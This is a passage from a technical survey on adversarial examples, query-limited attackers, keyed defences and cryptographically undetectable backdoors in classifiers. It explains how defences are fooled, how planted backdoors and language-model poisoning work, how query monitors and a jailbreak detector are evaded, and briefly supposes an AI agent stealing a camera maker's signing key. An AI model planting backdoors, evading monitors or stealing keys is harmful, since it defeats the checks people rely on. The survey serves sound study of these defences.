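Attackers rarely need an exact verifier. Marro and Lombardi used their exact distances to measure how much an attacker loses by relying on heuristics (fast methods without a guarantee). They ran six standard attacks plus random noise and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of the seven found.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess over the true distance, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
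| Average excess over the true distance, slower settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| Images with an excess below 1/255 (one colour step), faster settings | 77.8% | 98.7% |

If the nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.0500, an excess of 4.65% means that the attacks find one at about 0.0523. The seven attacks always found an adversarial example, and their average excess was 9.5% even on the network where they did worst. With the faster settings, the attacks took about eight hours in total on a desktop computer, or less than a second for each pair of image and network.

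On these networks, an unbounded attacker therefore has almost no advantage over someone with a desktop computer. The difference matters only for images whose nearest adversarial example is just within the perturbation budget, and an efficient attacker could make up for it, on average, with a budget a few per cent larger.

The measurements leave out the images for which the exact solver didn't finish, and the heuristics may do worse on those. The networks were also tiny, because nobody can compute exact distances on large ones for this many images. Still, if NP-hardness protected ordinary networks, we would expect the heuristics to miss by a wide margin at least sometimes, and the averages suggest there were few such cases.

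Marro and Lombardi propose using heuristic attacks to make Counter-Attack computationally practical, with a correction for how much these attacks overestimate, on average, the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Without the correction, the guarantee is one-sided, because a flagged input does have an adversarial example nearby, but an input that passes may have one that the heuristics missed. An attacker who knows which heuristics the defence uses can look for inputs on which they fail.

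### Defences that hide the gradient

Most of these heuristics follow the gradient, the slope of the classifier's score as the input changes. A designer can make them fail by making the gradient uninformative, without removing any adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks but had no certificates. They found that seven relied on uninformative gradients.

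The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which this happens:

- The defence includes a step with no useful slope. For example, if it rounds every pixel to a few levels, a tiny change to the input usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero.
- The defence changes the input or the network at random, so the gradient differs each time.
- The defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output back in, which makes the gradient vanish or explode.

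Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each of these. Against rounding, for instance, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there. This gradient is slightly wrong but still points towards the other label. Against randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

These defences relied only on the difficulty of attacking them with one method. Unlike the signature constructions, they came with no proof that every efficient attack would solve a hard problem, so a new method could succeed.

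Testing for this failure is difficult. One common warning sign, described in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so one who does worse must be using the wrong method. Researchers came to use a checklist of five such signs, and treated a defence that showed none of them as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that some defences pass the checklist even though their gradients are uninformative.

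The 2026 verification competition included a test with networks of 1.7 million parameters and 60 properties to check. The test's designers made some of the properties fail only on inputs that gradient search has trouble finding. A deliberately simple gradient-based tool found no such inputs. The winning verifier, from the team that proposed the test, found them for 45 of the 60 properties, and another team's verifier found them for 39.

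## Attackers limited in queries or kept from a secret key

A defender can keep part of the model secret instead of hiding the gradient, so that the attacker lacks information as well as computing power. In the earlier example with a secret 20-bit string, an attacker limited to 1,000 queries would almost always fail, even with unlimited computing power.

### How many queries an attack needs

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) measures how much protection a limit on queries gives. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples or any random choices made in training. The attacker submits up to q inputs, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers, and learns which of two labels the classifier gives each one. The attacker then loses access to the classifier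 and must fix a rule for changing every possible input. The query complexity is the smallest q with which some attacker can, for at least 99% of training sets, reach half the adversarial risk of an attacker who knows the classifier exactly.

The training examples have to stay secret. If training involves no random choices, an attacker who had them could train an identical classifier and would need no queries.

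The lower bound comes from counting. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so the attacker ends up with one of at most 2^q rules. Suppose no single rule works against more than a fraction p of the classifiers that training might produce. To cover 99% of them, he needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99/p).

If p is one in a million, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe a small p as high entropy of the decision boundary, meaning that the boundary could lie in many different places and a rule that works for one of them fails for most others.

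The bound can be far too low. In the 20-bit example with a budget of 20 flips, it is only 19 queries, but the attacker needs about a million because each query tests one string. The bound can never exceed the number of random bits the attacker is missing.

| Classifier | Data | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, 2m training examples | Two parallel line segments | At least proportional to m |
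| Straight line | Two parallel line segments | A constant number |
| Quadratic network | Two spheres in d dimensions | At least proportional to d (partly conjecture) |

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. Each stretch of its boundary depends only on nearby examples, so an attacker who queries one region learns nothing about the boundary in distant regions. If the boundary is a straight line, an attacker can find two points on it with two binary searches, and those points determine the whole line. The theorem for nearest-neighbour classifiers requires the attacker to get close to the full white-box risk, not just half of it.

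These figures are for an attack on the whole distribution. An attacker who wants a single input misclassified can query only around that input, which makes the nearest-neighbour classifier much easier to attack.

The quadratic network classifies points by whether they lie at distance 1 or 1.3 from the origin, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. One such network in d = 500 dimensions had an estimated error of 10⁻²⁰, yet an unbounded attacker could fool it on about half of all inputs with changes of length 0.18. Głuch and Urbanke prove the bound for a simplified model of the network's errors and conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack. Because describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, they expect roughly d² queries, or 250,000 here, to be enough for an attack.

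They also prove that accuracy alone gives some protection, if the errors don't concentrate on particular inputs. The guarantee is small. When a white-box attacker could fool the classifier half the time, their formula gives at best 64 queries for an error of 10⁻²⁰ and 5 for an error of 1%.

Finally, they describe a universal defence that adds randomness to any classifier and at most doubles its error. The number of queries it withstands is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the perturbation budget, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072, so withstanding 1,000 queries would limit the budget to about 1/55,000 of that distance, ignoring a constant factor.

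### Perfect attackers and robust learning

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, connect the number of queries with the amount of data that robust learning takes. Their perfect attacker receives a set of inputs and finds an adversarial example for every input that has one. Suppose the attacker can do this for every classifier in some class by querying a fixed number of points per input, all within the perturbation budget. A learner can then add the points the attacker would query to the training set, with the correct labels. If a classifier from the class gets all of them right, the perfect attacker finds no adversarial examples, which means the original training inputs have none.

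So if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier and meets a technical condition, robust learning takes little more data than ordinary learning from imperfect labels. If it takes much more, no such attacker exists, and Ashtiani and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples must be hard to find.

That conclusion is too strong, because an attacker can be very good without being perfect. Suppose the classifier divides the plane with a straight line and the attacker may move a point by up to distance 1. If distance means horizontal plus vertical movement, the permitted region is a diamond, and the attacker can find out whether it contains an adversarial example by querying its four corners. With straight-line distance the region is a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, since the line may cut off a sliver between the queried points. But if the attacker may go 1% further,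 he can query the corners of a 23-sided polygon drawn around the disc, and at least one corner will be an adversarial example whenever the disc contains one, so the defender gains almost nothing from the absence of a perfect attacker. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* avoids a similar problem, in a setting where the learner makes the queries, by limiting the attacker's numerical precision.

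*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) considers imperfect attackers and a learner who updates his classifier after each mistake. The number of successful attacks is then at most the maximum number of mistakes he could make in ordinary online learning. For example, if there are a million possible thresholds on a line and the learner rules out half of the remaining ones after each mistake, at most about 20 attacks succeed. This bound requires him to find out the true label after every attack.

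### A public method with a secret key

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) applied Kerckhoffs's principle to classifiers. This is the rule in cryptography that only the key should need to stay secret. Their key is a secret order in which they shuffle the pixels of every image, and they train the network on the shuffled images. The attacker knows the architecture and the data and sees the output labels, but doesn't know the order. An image of 28 × 28 pixels has about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders.

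They tested four attacks on 1,000 images from each of two datasets.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Error under attack, ordinary network | 92–100% | 61–100% |
| Error under attack, shuffled pixels | 9–18% | 12–28% |
| Extra error on clean images from shuffling | 0.4–2 points | 2.6–4 points |

Taran and colleagues offer no proof of security, and the number of keys is poor evidence for it. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, but hobbyists break it by counting how often each letter appears. An attacker also doesn't need to find the key, only an input that the network gets wrong. The paper left gradient-free attacks, which can work from the network's answers alone, to future work.

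They also require a key with at least as much entropy as the image. This resembles Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy, but Shannon's guarantee applies to a key that encrypts only one message, and each of these classifiers uses the same key for every image.

### Secret groupings of the labels

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, came closer to a cryptographic proof. Their classifier consists of M networks with two outputs each. For each network, the defender tosses a coin for every class and trains the network to tell the "heads" classes from the "tails" classes. For example, one network might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. The coin tosses give each class a codeword of M bits, and the table of codewords is the secret key. To label an image, the defender runs all the networks and finds the codeword closest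 to their outputs. The defender outputs that class if fewer than a fraction r of the bits differ, and otherwise rejects the image.

To get a cat picture classified as a dog, the attacker has to move the outputs close to the dog's codeword, which differs from the cat's in about half of the bits. The security assumption concerns networks that have cats and dogs on opposite sides and the other classes on random sides. It says that any permitted change to the cat picture, chosen without access to these networks, leaves at least a fraction δ of them unflipped. δ may shrink as the number of classes N grows, but more slowly than any power of 1/N. This assumption is about how neural networks behave when trained on random groupings and, unlike the hardness of factoring, doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power.

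Cats and dogs are on the same side in half of the networks, so the attacker needs no flip there. In the other half he fails at a rate of at least δ. Each output therefore disagrees with the dog's codeword with probability at least δ/2, and the chance that the total stays below r is at most

exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²).

With δ = 0.3, r = 0.05 and M = 1,000, this is 2 × 10⁻⁹. With δ = 0.1 there would be no guarantee. The defender can't make r much smaller, because r has to exceed the ordinary error of the individual networks to avoid rejecting too many clean images. Robust training usually raises that error, so it doesn't combine well with this defence.

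The attacker may send one round of queries, all chosen before he sees any answers. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues write that adversarial error against such an attacker converges to twice the ordinary error as the number of classes grows. Their theorem instead turns a successful attack on the whole ensemble into an attack on single random networks, whose failure rate approaches 2r as M grows. If δ stays above 2r, the bound on the ensemble's own error goes to zero.

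The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that removing one network almost never changes the answer to a query. But an attacker can submit a distorted cat image on which about a fraction r of the networks disagree with the cat's codeword. With the numbers above, a single network then determines the answer about 6% of the time, so answers can reveal something about individual networks.

Głuch and Urbanke's counting argument gives a weaker guarantee without this step. With ten classes and the option to reject, Q queries can produce at most 11^Q sequences of answers, so the attacker chooses among at most 11^Q changes. With 1,000 networks, an attacker who makes five queries has at most a 0.3% chance of success. With 10,000 networks, the bound is about the same for 80 queries. The guarantee holds even if queries depend on earlier answers, but the defender has to train more than 100 networks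 for each query he wants to withstand.

Shi and colleagues tested their assumption on CIFAR-10 with 40 random networks and two attacks computed on an ordinary ten-class network, at a budget of 8/255. For most pairs of classes, the attacks failed on a substantial share of the networks. The frog class was an exception, because the attacks could push many images towards "frog" on nearly all networks. Shi and colleagues suggest that a network learns to detect frogs separately, whichever group frogs are in. The test can't confirm the assumption for every permitted change because it used only two attacks, and with only ten classes it gives little evidence about what happens as N grows.

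They also attacked complete ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten rounds of queries, more rounds than the theorem covers. The ensembles resisted the attack well when r was small, although rejections counted as successes for the defender. The attack was fairly weak, taking a single gradient step on a two-layer network.

### Keyed detectors in 2026

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a secret key to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The method scales each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it to the next prime up or down, depending on a secret bit, so 0.38 becomes 38 and then 37 or 41. The detector compares the image's neighbours among the rounded images with its neighbours inside an ordinary network, and a mismatch suggests an attack. Its accuracy was above 95% on 12 of 13 standard attacks. Detection fell to 84–90%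 against attackers who knew everything except the secret bits and adapted to the detector.

The proofs use geometry to show, under assumptions about the network and the data, that an adversarial change affects the two sets of neighbours differently. They don't tie the difficulty of an attack to factoring, a lattice problem or any other problem cryptographers have studied. They also make little use of the secrecy of the bits, since the theorem that a large enough change can alter the rounding holds for any choice of bits. Cryptographers would consider a signature scheme broken if it failed 10% of the time.

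Other keyed schemes of 2026 have the same weakness. *CSGuard* (2026), a detector of forged watermarks in generated images, uses a secret matrix with about 215 million entries and bases its security claim on the number of possible matrices. But anyone who saw the matrix's outputs for 16,384 independent inputs could recover it by solving linear equations, so its security depends on hiding those outputs, not on the size of the key. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) proves that an attacker can't uniquely identify its key, but this doesn't rule out finding another key that works just as well. The paper leaves the computational difficulty of key recovery to future work.

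*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a key to disguise a network's internal layout and claims only to make attacks harder. *SpanKey* (2026), which uses a key to control access to a network, states that it offers no cryptographic guarantee and relies partly on limiting queries per account.

### Attacks made on a substitute model

The main objection to all these defences is that an attacker may need little access to the target. He can train or download a substitute, compute adversarial examples on it with white-box access, and send them to the target. If this attack reaches half the white-box risk without any queries, the query complexity is zero.

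Such attacks work on current commercial models, though not reliably. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) used five public models as substitutes to craft images that closed models would interpret as showing something the attacker chose. At a success threshold of 0.8, its attack succeeded 17.7% to 54.3% of the time, depending on the target. An older attack succeeded 2.1% to 22.4% of the time at that threshold, and 0.2% to 6.4% at 0.9. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which also queries its targets only after computing the attack, found that success rates on many of them approach zero under the strictest criteria.

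The defender can respond by making his model unlike any available substitute. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), attacks on the older model GPT-4o succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one substitute, 41% with two together and 45% with four. The same attack succeeded in 82% of attempts against an image encoder of the type it was built for, but in only 39% to 52% against three others. These rough figures from small tests suggest that an unusual design reduces the danger but does not remove it.

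Głuch and Urbanke's lower bounds already cover this kind of attack, because they allow the attacker unlimited computing power and as many substitutes as he likes. But it is hard to show that a real network meets the conditions for these bounds. A secret key or training set helps only if different secrets lead to different adversarial examples, and the success of substitutes shows that many networks with different training share adversarial examples. Shi and colleagues chose random groupings to prevent this overlap, but the frog class shows that this doesn't always work.

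With enough queries, an attacker can also copy the target network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) showed how to recover a ReLU network's parameters from only the labels it outputs. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found that the method's running time can grow exponentially with the network's depth, because some neurons almost never switch off. They also proposed a way around the problem. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) made extraction several orders of magnitude faster in tests on small networks.

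### Limiting and monitoring queries

The effectiveness of a query limit depends on how well the defender can tell users apart. According to Shi and colleagues, attacks that work directly from the target's labels take at least 10,000 queries, each depending on earlier answers. If each account were limited to 100 queries a day, 10,000 queries would take 100 days with one account but only one day with 100 accounts.

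Defenders can also look for suspicious patterns in queries. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) analysed query histories to stop people from copying a decision tree, and an attacker who hid each query among 40 harmless ones still couldn't extract the whole tree. Later monitors look for series of very similar inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that this can also flag innocent users, such as someone who submits consecutive frames from a security camera.

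Monitors do well against attacks not designed to evade them. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight, a leading monitor, caught between 95% and 100% of existing attacks but failed against an attack adapted to it. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), an attack on deployed safety classifiers took about 660,000 queries and raised many flags. Monitoring across many requests might detect such an attack.

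*MISLEADER* (2025) argues that detection becomes unreliable or impossible when the attacker's queries look like ordinary use. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) points out that query detectors observe only the submitted inputs, not how the attacker uses the answers to train his own model.

Some monitors have a mathematical guarantee that depends on how attackers behave. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one that checks conversations for attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. The guarantee holds only if the measured harmfulness of messages rises on average once an attack begins and does not rise in innocent conversations. But in role-play attacks, each message can look harmless on its own. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful attack. The monitor flagged about 12% of these and 15% of the clean conversations.

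## Whether natural data could hide structure that efficient attackers cannot exploit

A defender who can't limit queries or keep a key secret needs the attack itself to be computationally hard. In the constructions with proofs, a designer built that hardness into the data. Nobody designs photographs, speech or ordinary text this way, so any hardness in them would be accidental.

### What would have to be true

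For natural data to hide structure that efficient attackers cannot exploit, most inputs to some accurate classifier would need an adversarial example within some perturbation budget. Every efficient algorithm given that classifier and a fresh input would also have to fail to find such an example in most cases.

An attacker needs only one adversarial example near each input, so hard-to-find examples don't protect a classifier if an easy one is also nearby. On ordinary networks, gradient search usually finds one within a second. A defender would therefore have to remove the easy examples first, for instance by adversarial training, and hope that the remaining ones are hard to find.

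Nobody knows whether any existing network has adversarial examples that efficient attackers cannot find, since a failed attack doesn't show whether any exist. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates that cover only efficient attackers, which might give better bounds for training methods that already seem to resist attacks. So far they have proved such bounds only for classifiers that check signatures.

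### Evidence from images

Garg and colleagues point to the size of the search space, which is still the main argument for hidden hardness. But a large space protects a secret only if attackers can't learn from wrong guesses where to look next. Changing one input bit of a good hash function changes about half of the output bits, so a guess that is almost right looks no better than any other wrong guess. Attackers can get hints from ordinary networks, which is why gradient attacks work on them.

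*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that nearly all cryptographic systems do arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite groups, where a small change can destroy security. It adds that models that learn from noisy data can't easily express such operations, and that constructions with less rigid structure have almost always turned out to be insecure.

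Polynomial-time attacks provably succeed on data with independent parts, but the proof doesn't cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Signed data also have dependent parts, and nobody can fill in a missing signature without the signing key. Image generators, however, can convincingly fill in a missing part of a photograph, which suggests that efficient programs can reproduce most of the dependence that people notice. Photographs could still contain subtler patterns that people don't notice and generators don't reproduce.

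Degwekar and colleagues doubt that image classification hides one-way functions. They were discussing robust classifiers that are hard to learn, so their doubt applies here only by analogy. Still, there is no obvious reason for photographs to encode a hard search problem. The evidence is clearly against such a hidden problem for ordinary networks, but there is little evidence either way for adversarially trained ones.

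### Putting the hardness into the model

A gap on photographs is much easier to create if the hardness can be in the classifier instead of the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can do this. The backdoor consists of two programs. One trains a classifier and outputs a secret key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different label.

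The construction that works for every classifier uses digital signatures. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 eight-bit colour values. The trainer reserves the lowest bit of 388 of these values, four for a label and 384 for a signature. The new classifier checks whether the signature is valid for the rest of the image, including the four label bits. If it is, the classifier outputs the label in those bits. Otherwise, it returns the output of the original classifier h.

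To have a cat labelled as a frog, the key holder writes the four-bit label for "frog" into the four bits, signs the result and writes the signature into the other 384. No colour value changes by more than 1/255. Someone without the key can read the classifier's code and see the signature check, but would have to forge a signature to exploit it.

Suppose the trainer adds this check to the certifiable network of Melis and colleagues, whose certificates cover 65.08% of images at a budget of 2/255. The key holder and an unbounded attacker can then fool the classifier on every image. An efficient attacker without the key can fool it on at most 34.92% of images, apart from the negligible chance of a forgery, because an attack without a forgery must also fool the original network. This separates efficient from unbounded attackers on real photographs without requiring any hidden structure in them.

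The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues states that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor with two properties:

- It is black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm that only submits inputs and reads outputs can tell the backdoored classifier from an honest one.
- It is non-replicable, meaning that seeing many backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone to make a new one.

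Both follow from the security of the signatures. The two classifiers differ only on inputs with a valid signature, and signatures on some images don't help an attacker sign others. If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, every input to the new one would have an adversarial example that only the key holder could find.

The classifier is then robust against everyone else, but not because of the check, since the original classifier is at least as robust without it, as in the toy example at the start. Hardness helps a defender only if it is in the data, so that every other classifier he could train is also vulnerable to unbounded attackers.

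*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that training on labels could create such a hidden rule by accident. Kaneko considers attackers who use only the labels of training examples to plant a rule for recognizing trigger inputs. A training procedure that installs such a rule is an algorithm for learning it, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. In tests on four language models, the attacker could plant a rule with an easily learned secret, and the defender could recover it. When the rule was based on a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

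This result doesn't rule out every kind of hidden weakness, because someone can know how to recognize a trigger without being able to make one. A public verification key, for example, lets someone check signatures but not produce them.

### Backdoors that don't show in the weights

The signature check is visible to anyone who inspects the code. For a particular type of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a white-box undetectable backdoor, which no efficient algorithm can detect even with all the weights and training data. The network uses random Fourier features and computes

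h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of the matching coordinates of gᵢ and x. The vectors gᵢ and shifts bᵢ are random, and training chooses only the weights wᵢ.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector k and draws each gᵢ so that ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 2.5 or −1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a period, plus or minus some whole number of periods, which reverses the sign of each cosine. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the label.

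The proof shows that no efficient algorithm can tell the doctored vectors from honest random ones, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers, and that the score is never extremely close to zero. With d coordinates, the key changes only d^(1/c) of them, for any constant c the trainer chooses. For d = 10,000 and c = 4, that is 10 coordinates. But the lattice problem then has only 10 dimensions and is far too easy, so a secure version would have to change hundreds of coordinates.

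Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software. Their statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored networks and clean ones. This confirms that the construction is practical to program, but a few tests failing to detect the backdoor is weak evidence that all efficient tests would fail, so that claim still depends on the lattice assumption.

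Goldwasser and colleagues describe such backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. If the assumption holds, no efficient program can correctly certify clean networks of this type at the backdoor's budget, because such a program could also distinguish them from backdoored ones, which have adversarial examples everywhere. The obstacle doesn't extend to networks for which honest training reliably produces valid certificates, because checking the certificates would expose a backdoor within the certified radius.

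This construction also doesn't make the network robust against attackers who weren't given the key. The key holder adds the same vector k every time, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. More seriously, Bogdanov and colleagues report that attackers can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides, without knowing the key.

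Later work studies undetectable backdoors in networks closer to those people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in trained image classifiers by hiding a faint signal under random noise in the weights. The backdoor succeeded on more than 93% of CIFAR-10 inputs and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points. Detecting it is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of distinguishing pure noise from noise with slightly more variance along an unknown direction with few nonzero coordinates.

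The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has added noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no ordinary training run would produce such a copy. Their own backdoor amplifies a direction the network already learned for telling two classes apart, and they conjecture that nobody can detect this backdoor in practice. They find the direction by fitting a linear classifier to the network's internal activations, which outsiders with the weights and some images could presumably do too. Neither backdoor prevents ordinary attacks, so undetectability here doesn't imply computational robustness.

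### Hard problems in an honest random layer

Bogdanov and colleagues found a hard search problem in networks that nobody has tampered with. The first layer of these networks multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix A that has far fewer rows than columns. Two inputs collide if the network gives them almost the same output. This happens when their difference z is a nonzero integer vector and every entry of Az is close to zero.

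Such vectors exist because there are so many candidates. With n = 1,000 and m = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1. A typical one produces outputs of about 32 per row, and the best produces about 0.03. The best known efficient algorithm reaches only about 10, ignoring constant factors. Under a standard lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm comes close to the best.

A dishonest trainer can pick z first and then draw a matrix that maps z close to zero. Even an observer with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish this matrix from an honestly drawn one if m/n is small. The table compares this backdoor with the two from 2022.

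| Backdoor | Who can't detect it | Does one example reveal the key? | Can outsiders match the key holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Efficient observers limited to queries | No | Only where the original classifier is weak |
| Random Fourier features | Efficient observers with all the weights | Yes | Yes |
| Random first layer | Almost anyone, even if unbounded | Yes | No |

The last row is the best evidence that an ordinary network component can contain cryptographic hardness. But the hardness comes from the random matrix, not from the images. A collision also isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it causes a wrong label only if the two inputs have different true labels. If every pixel value changes by one step and the output stays the same, for example, the network has behaved correctly.

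The theorem also requires that the later layers never bring distant points close together. This excludes a normal classifier, which has to reduce its internal values to a few class scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for another program to classify.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor that he can't detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, explain the idea with a program that adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To compute 37 + 45, the defender draws a random number, say 62. He asks for 37 + 62, which is 99, then for 45 − 62, which is 83 modulo 100, and finally for 99 + 83, which is 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so the majority result of many runs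 is almost always right.

An attacker who corrupted the answer to 37 + 45 would gain nothing, because the defender almost never asks that question. The same approach works for a classifier or predictor if the correct labels nearly follow a suitable mathematical rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The defender computes the label of one input from the model's answers on other, random-looking inputs, and doesn't need to see the weights.

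Averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input is less reliable than the method Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use, because a dishonest trainer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of an input. But their method works out the label of one input from the labels of random others, and nobody knows how to do that for photographs. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) also proves that efficient defence against backdoors with randomly chosen triggers is impossible when the class of models is rich enough to include obfuscated programs, whose code no efficient algorithm can make sense of.

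### Signing inputs at the source

If natural data contain no useful hardness, the people who record them can add some. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for this. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file and signs it together with a record of how the file was made. An editing program can add a new signed record that refers to the earlier one. The recipient checks the signatures against a list of trusted signers.

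A classifier that accepts only photographs signed by certain cameras corresponds to the version of the signature construction with one global key. An efficient attacker can't change the signed content at all without causing a rejection. This protection rests on computational hardness and holds for any perturbation budget.

A signature secures the file's origin and its integrity after signing, provided that the signing keys stay secret, but it doesn't secure the scene in front of the camera. As with the stickers on the stop sign, a camera that hasn't been tampered with will sign a picture of a staged event or a printed adversarial image. For the print, the attacker has to find a change that still works after printing and photographing, but the signature doesn't make that search harder.

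Even harmless edits invalidate the camera's signature, so a practical system usually has to accept signatures from editing software too. An attacker who can make an adversarial change with trusted software will then get a valid signature for it. The record may show that someone edited the picture, but the classifier still has to distinguish harmless edits from adversarial ones.

Most existing pictures have no signature, and anyone can remove the signature from a file that has one. A classifier that labels unsigned pictures therefore lets an attacker bypass the check, while one that rejects them can't be used on most photographs. Signing is most practical where one organization controls both the cameras and the classifier, as in a factory or a car.

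## Attack cost when the attacker is a capable AI system

A signature on a photograph protects a classifier only while forging it takes more computation than an attacker has. A query limit or a secret shuffle of the pixels also protects it only while the attacker lacks the resources to defeat it, though those resources may be accounts or research time instead of computation. AI can now do much of this work, and how much that helps an attacker depends on why the defence is hard to break. Some defences come with a proof that any efficient attack would also solve a problem that is believed, but not proved, to be hard. Defences without such a proof are often hard to break only because few people know how.

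### Proofs that already cover AI

The proof for signed images converts any efficient attacker into a signature forger, however the attacker works. It therefore also applies when the efficient attacker is a trained neural network. The definition limits only the size of the attacker's circuit, so the computation used to train the network doesn't count against the limit.

Suppose a model performs two trillion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) and writes a million tokens during an attack. That is 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 2⁶¹, which is easily enough to search all 40-bit keys. But trying 2¹²⁸ keys, even at one operation per key, would take as much computation as 10²⁰ such attacks.

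A more capable model may find a faster method than trying keys. In that case the hardness assumption was wrong, but the proof is still valid. The proof also covers only attackers who follow the rules of the security game, so an AI agent that steals the signing key from a camera maker's server doesn't contradict it.

### Weaknesses that AI found in cryptography in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers found with the language model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was evaluating as protection against quantum computers. The model needed about 60 hours to find this attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

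The other attack is on a version of the cipher AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that the attack is 200 to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones. Each extra bit in a key doubles the time needed to search for the key, so this speedup is like shortening a key by 8 to 10 bits. Neither attack affected systems in use.

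On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the results. One paper gives a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography more efficient. NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for encryption and ML-DSA for signatures, use such lattices. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time.

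A group of cryptographers reviewed the papers in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the new algorithm needs vastly more computation at the sizes now in use than older attacks, which are already far from feasible. The algorithm matters because larger versions of the standards would gain less security than people expected.

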